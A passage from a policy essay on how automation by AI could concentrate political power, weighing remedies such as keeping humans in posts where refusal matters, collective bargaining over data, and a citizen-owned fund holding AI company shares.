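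In Alaska, too, voters who paid no state income tax put pressure on their governor. The state abolished the tax in 1980 because it had so much oil money, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. Voters were angry when Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, to $1,022. He abandoned his campaign for re-election two years later, and the winner promised larger payments.

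This reply works against the claim that citizens without economic power must be ignored, but it is weaker against the claim that votes need protection. Pensioners live among relatives and neighbours who work, serve in the police and count ballots, and Alaska is part of a country whose courts and army its governor does not control. A government that lost an election would have to leave office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it. If machines did those jobs and obeyed whoever held the passwords, losing an election might no longer be enough to remove a government.

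### Keeping people in key posts

The most direct way to protect this barrier is to require humans to do the jobs where refusal matters, such as commanding soldiers, counting votes, prosecuting crimes and auditing campaign accounts. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The third in line carried out the order, so human officials are not a perfect barrier, but the refusals alerted the public, and the government soon had to appoint a new prosecutor.

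Requiring officials to approve AI recommendations would slow decisions that machines could make faster, and fear of rivals may lead states to abandon the requirement first in their armed forces, where it matters most. It could also become a formality. An official who has to review 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will soon approve nearly everything. A law would have to limit caseloads, protect officials from dismissal for refusing, and give them enough staff to check the recommendations. Those conditions would leave some power with people the government needs, even if most other work were automated.

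### Sharing the advantage

Other proposals would give people a new source of leverage to replace their labour. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and whoever can collect and process it on a large scale captures most of its value. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to form organisations that negotiate with AI developers over payment, reporting and permitted uses of their data, much as unions negotiate over wages.

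Organisations that bargain over the use of their members' data would make it harder to turn economic advantage into political influence, and would also reduce the advantage itself. A union of journalists could refuse to license its archive for a system that wrote political advertisements, and any payment would transfer some of the developers' income. But bargaining power is uneven. A specialist publisher has fresh research to withhold, while developers already have models trained on vast amounts of older text. A bus driver's messages are worth little alone and are easy to replace with somebody else's.

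Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. Their own plan also needs governments to grant an exemption from competition law, which may otherwise treat publishers that set terms together as a cartel. AI companies could lobby against that exemption as easily as against a regulation, but seeking it may still be the better strategy, because publishers would have a strong interest in lobbying for it.

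Wider ownership of AI companies would reduce the advantage more directly. If the companies were worth $10 trillion and a public fund held 20% of their shares on behalf of 340 million Americans, each person's stake would be worth about $5,900. At a 4% return, it would pay about $235 a year. That would not replace a wage, but the fund would have a fifth of the shareholder votes, which could matter a great deal if other owners were divided.

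Who cast those votes would also matter. If ministers did, the fund would give the government more power over the companies, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how the government might use that power. If citizens received income but no votes, they could grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Citizens could instead elect the fund's trustees, or direct how the fund votes their own shares.

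People must also be barred from selling their stakes. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply because they needed the money, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Alaskans cannot sell their right to future dividends. Tobin's argument for banning the sale of votes applies here too.

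Timing affects all of these proposals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI becomes far more capable, and recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Workers can still strike for a share of AI capital, and governments still need workers' taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where automation leads, people who wait will have much less to bargain with.
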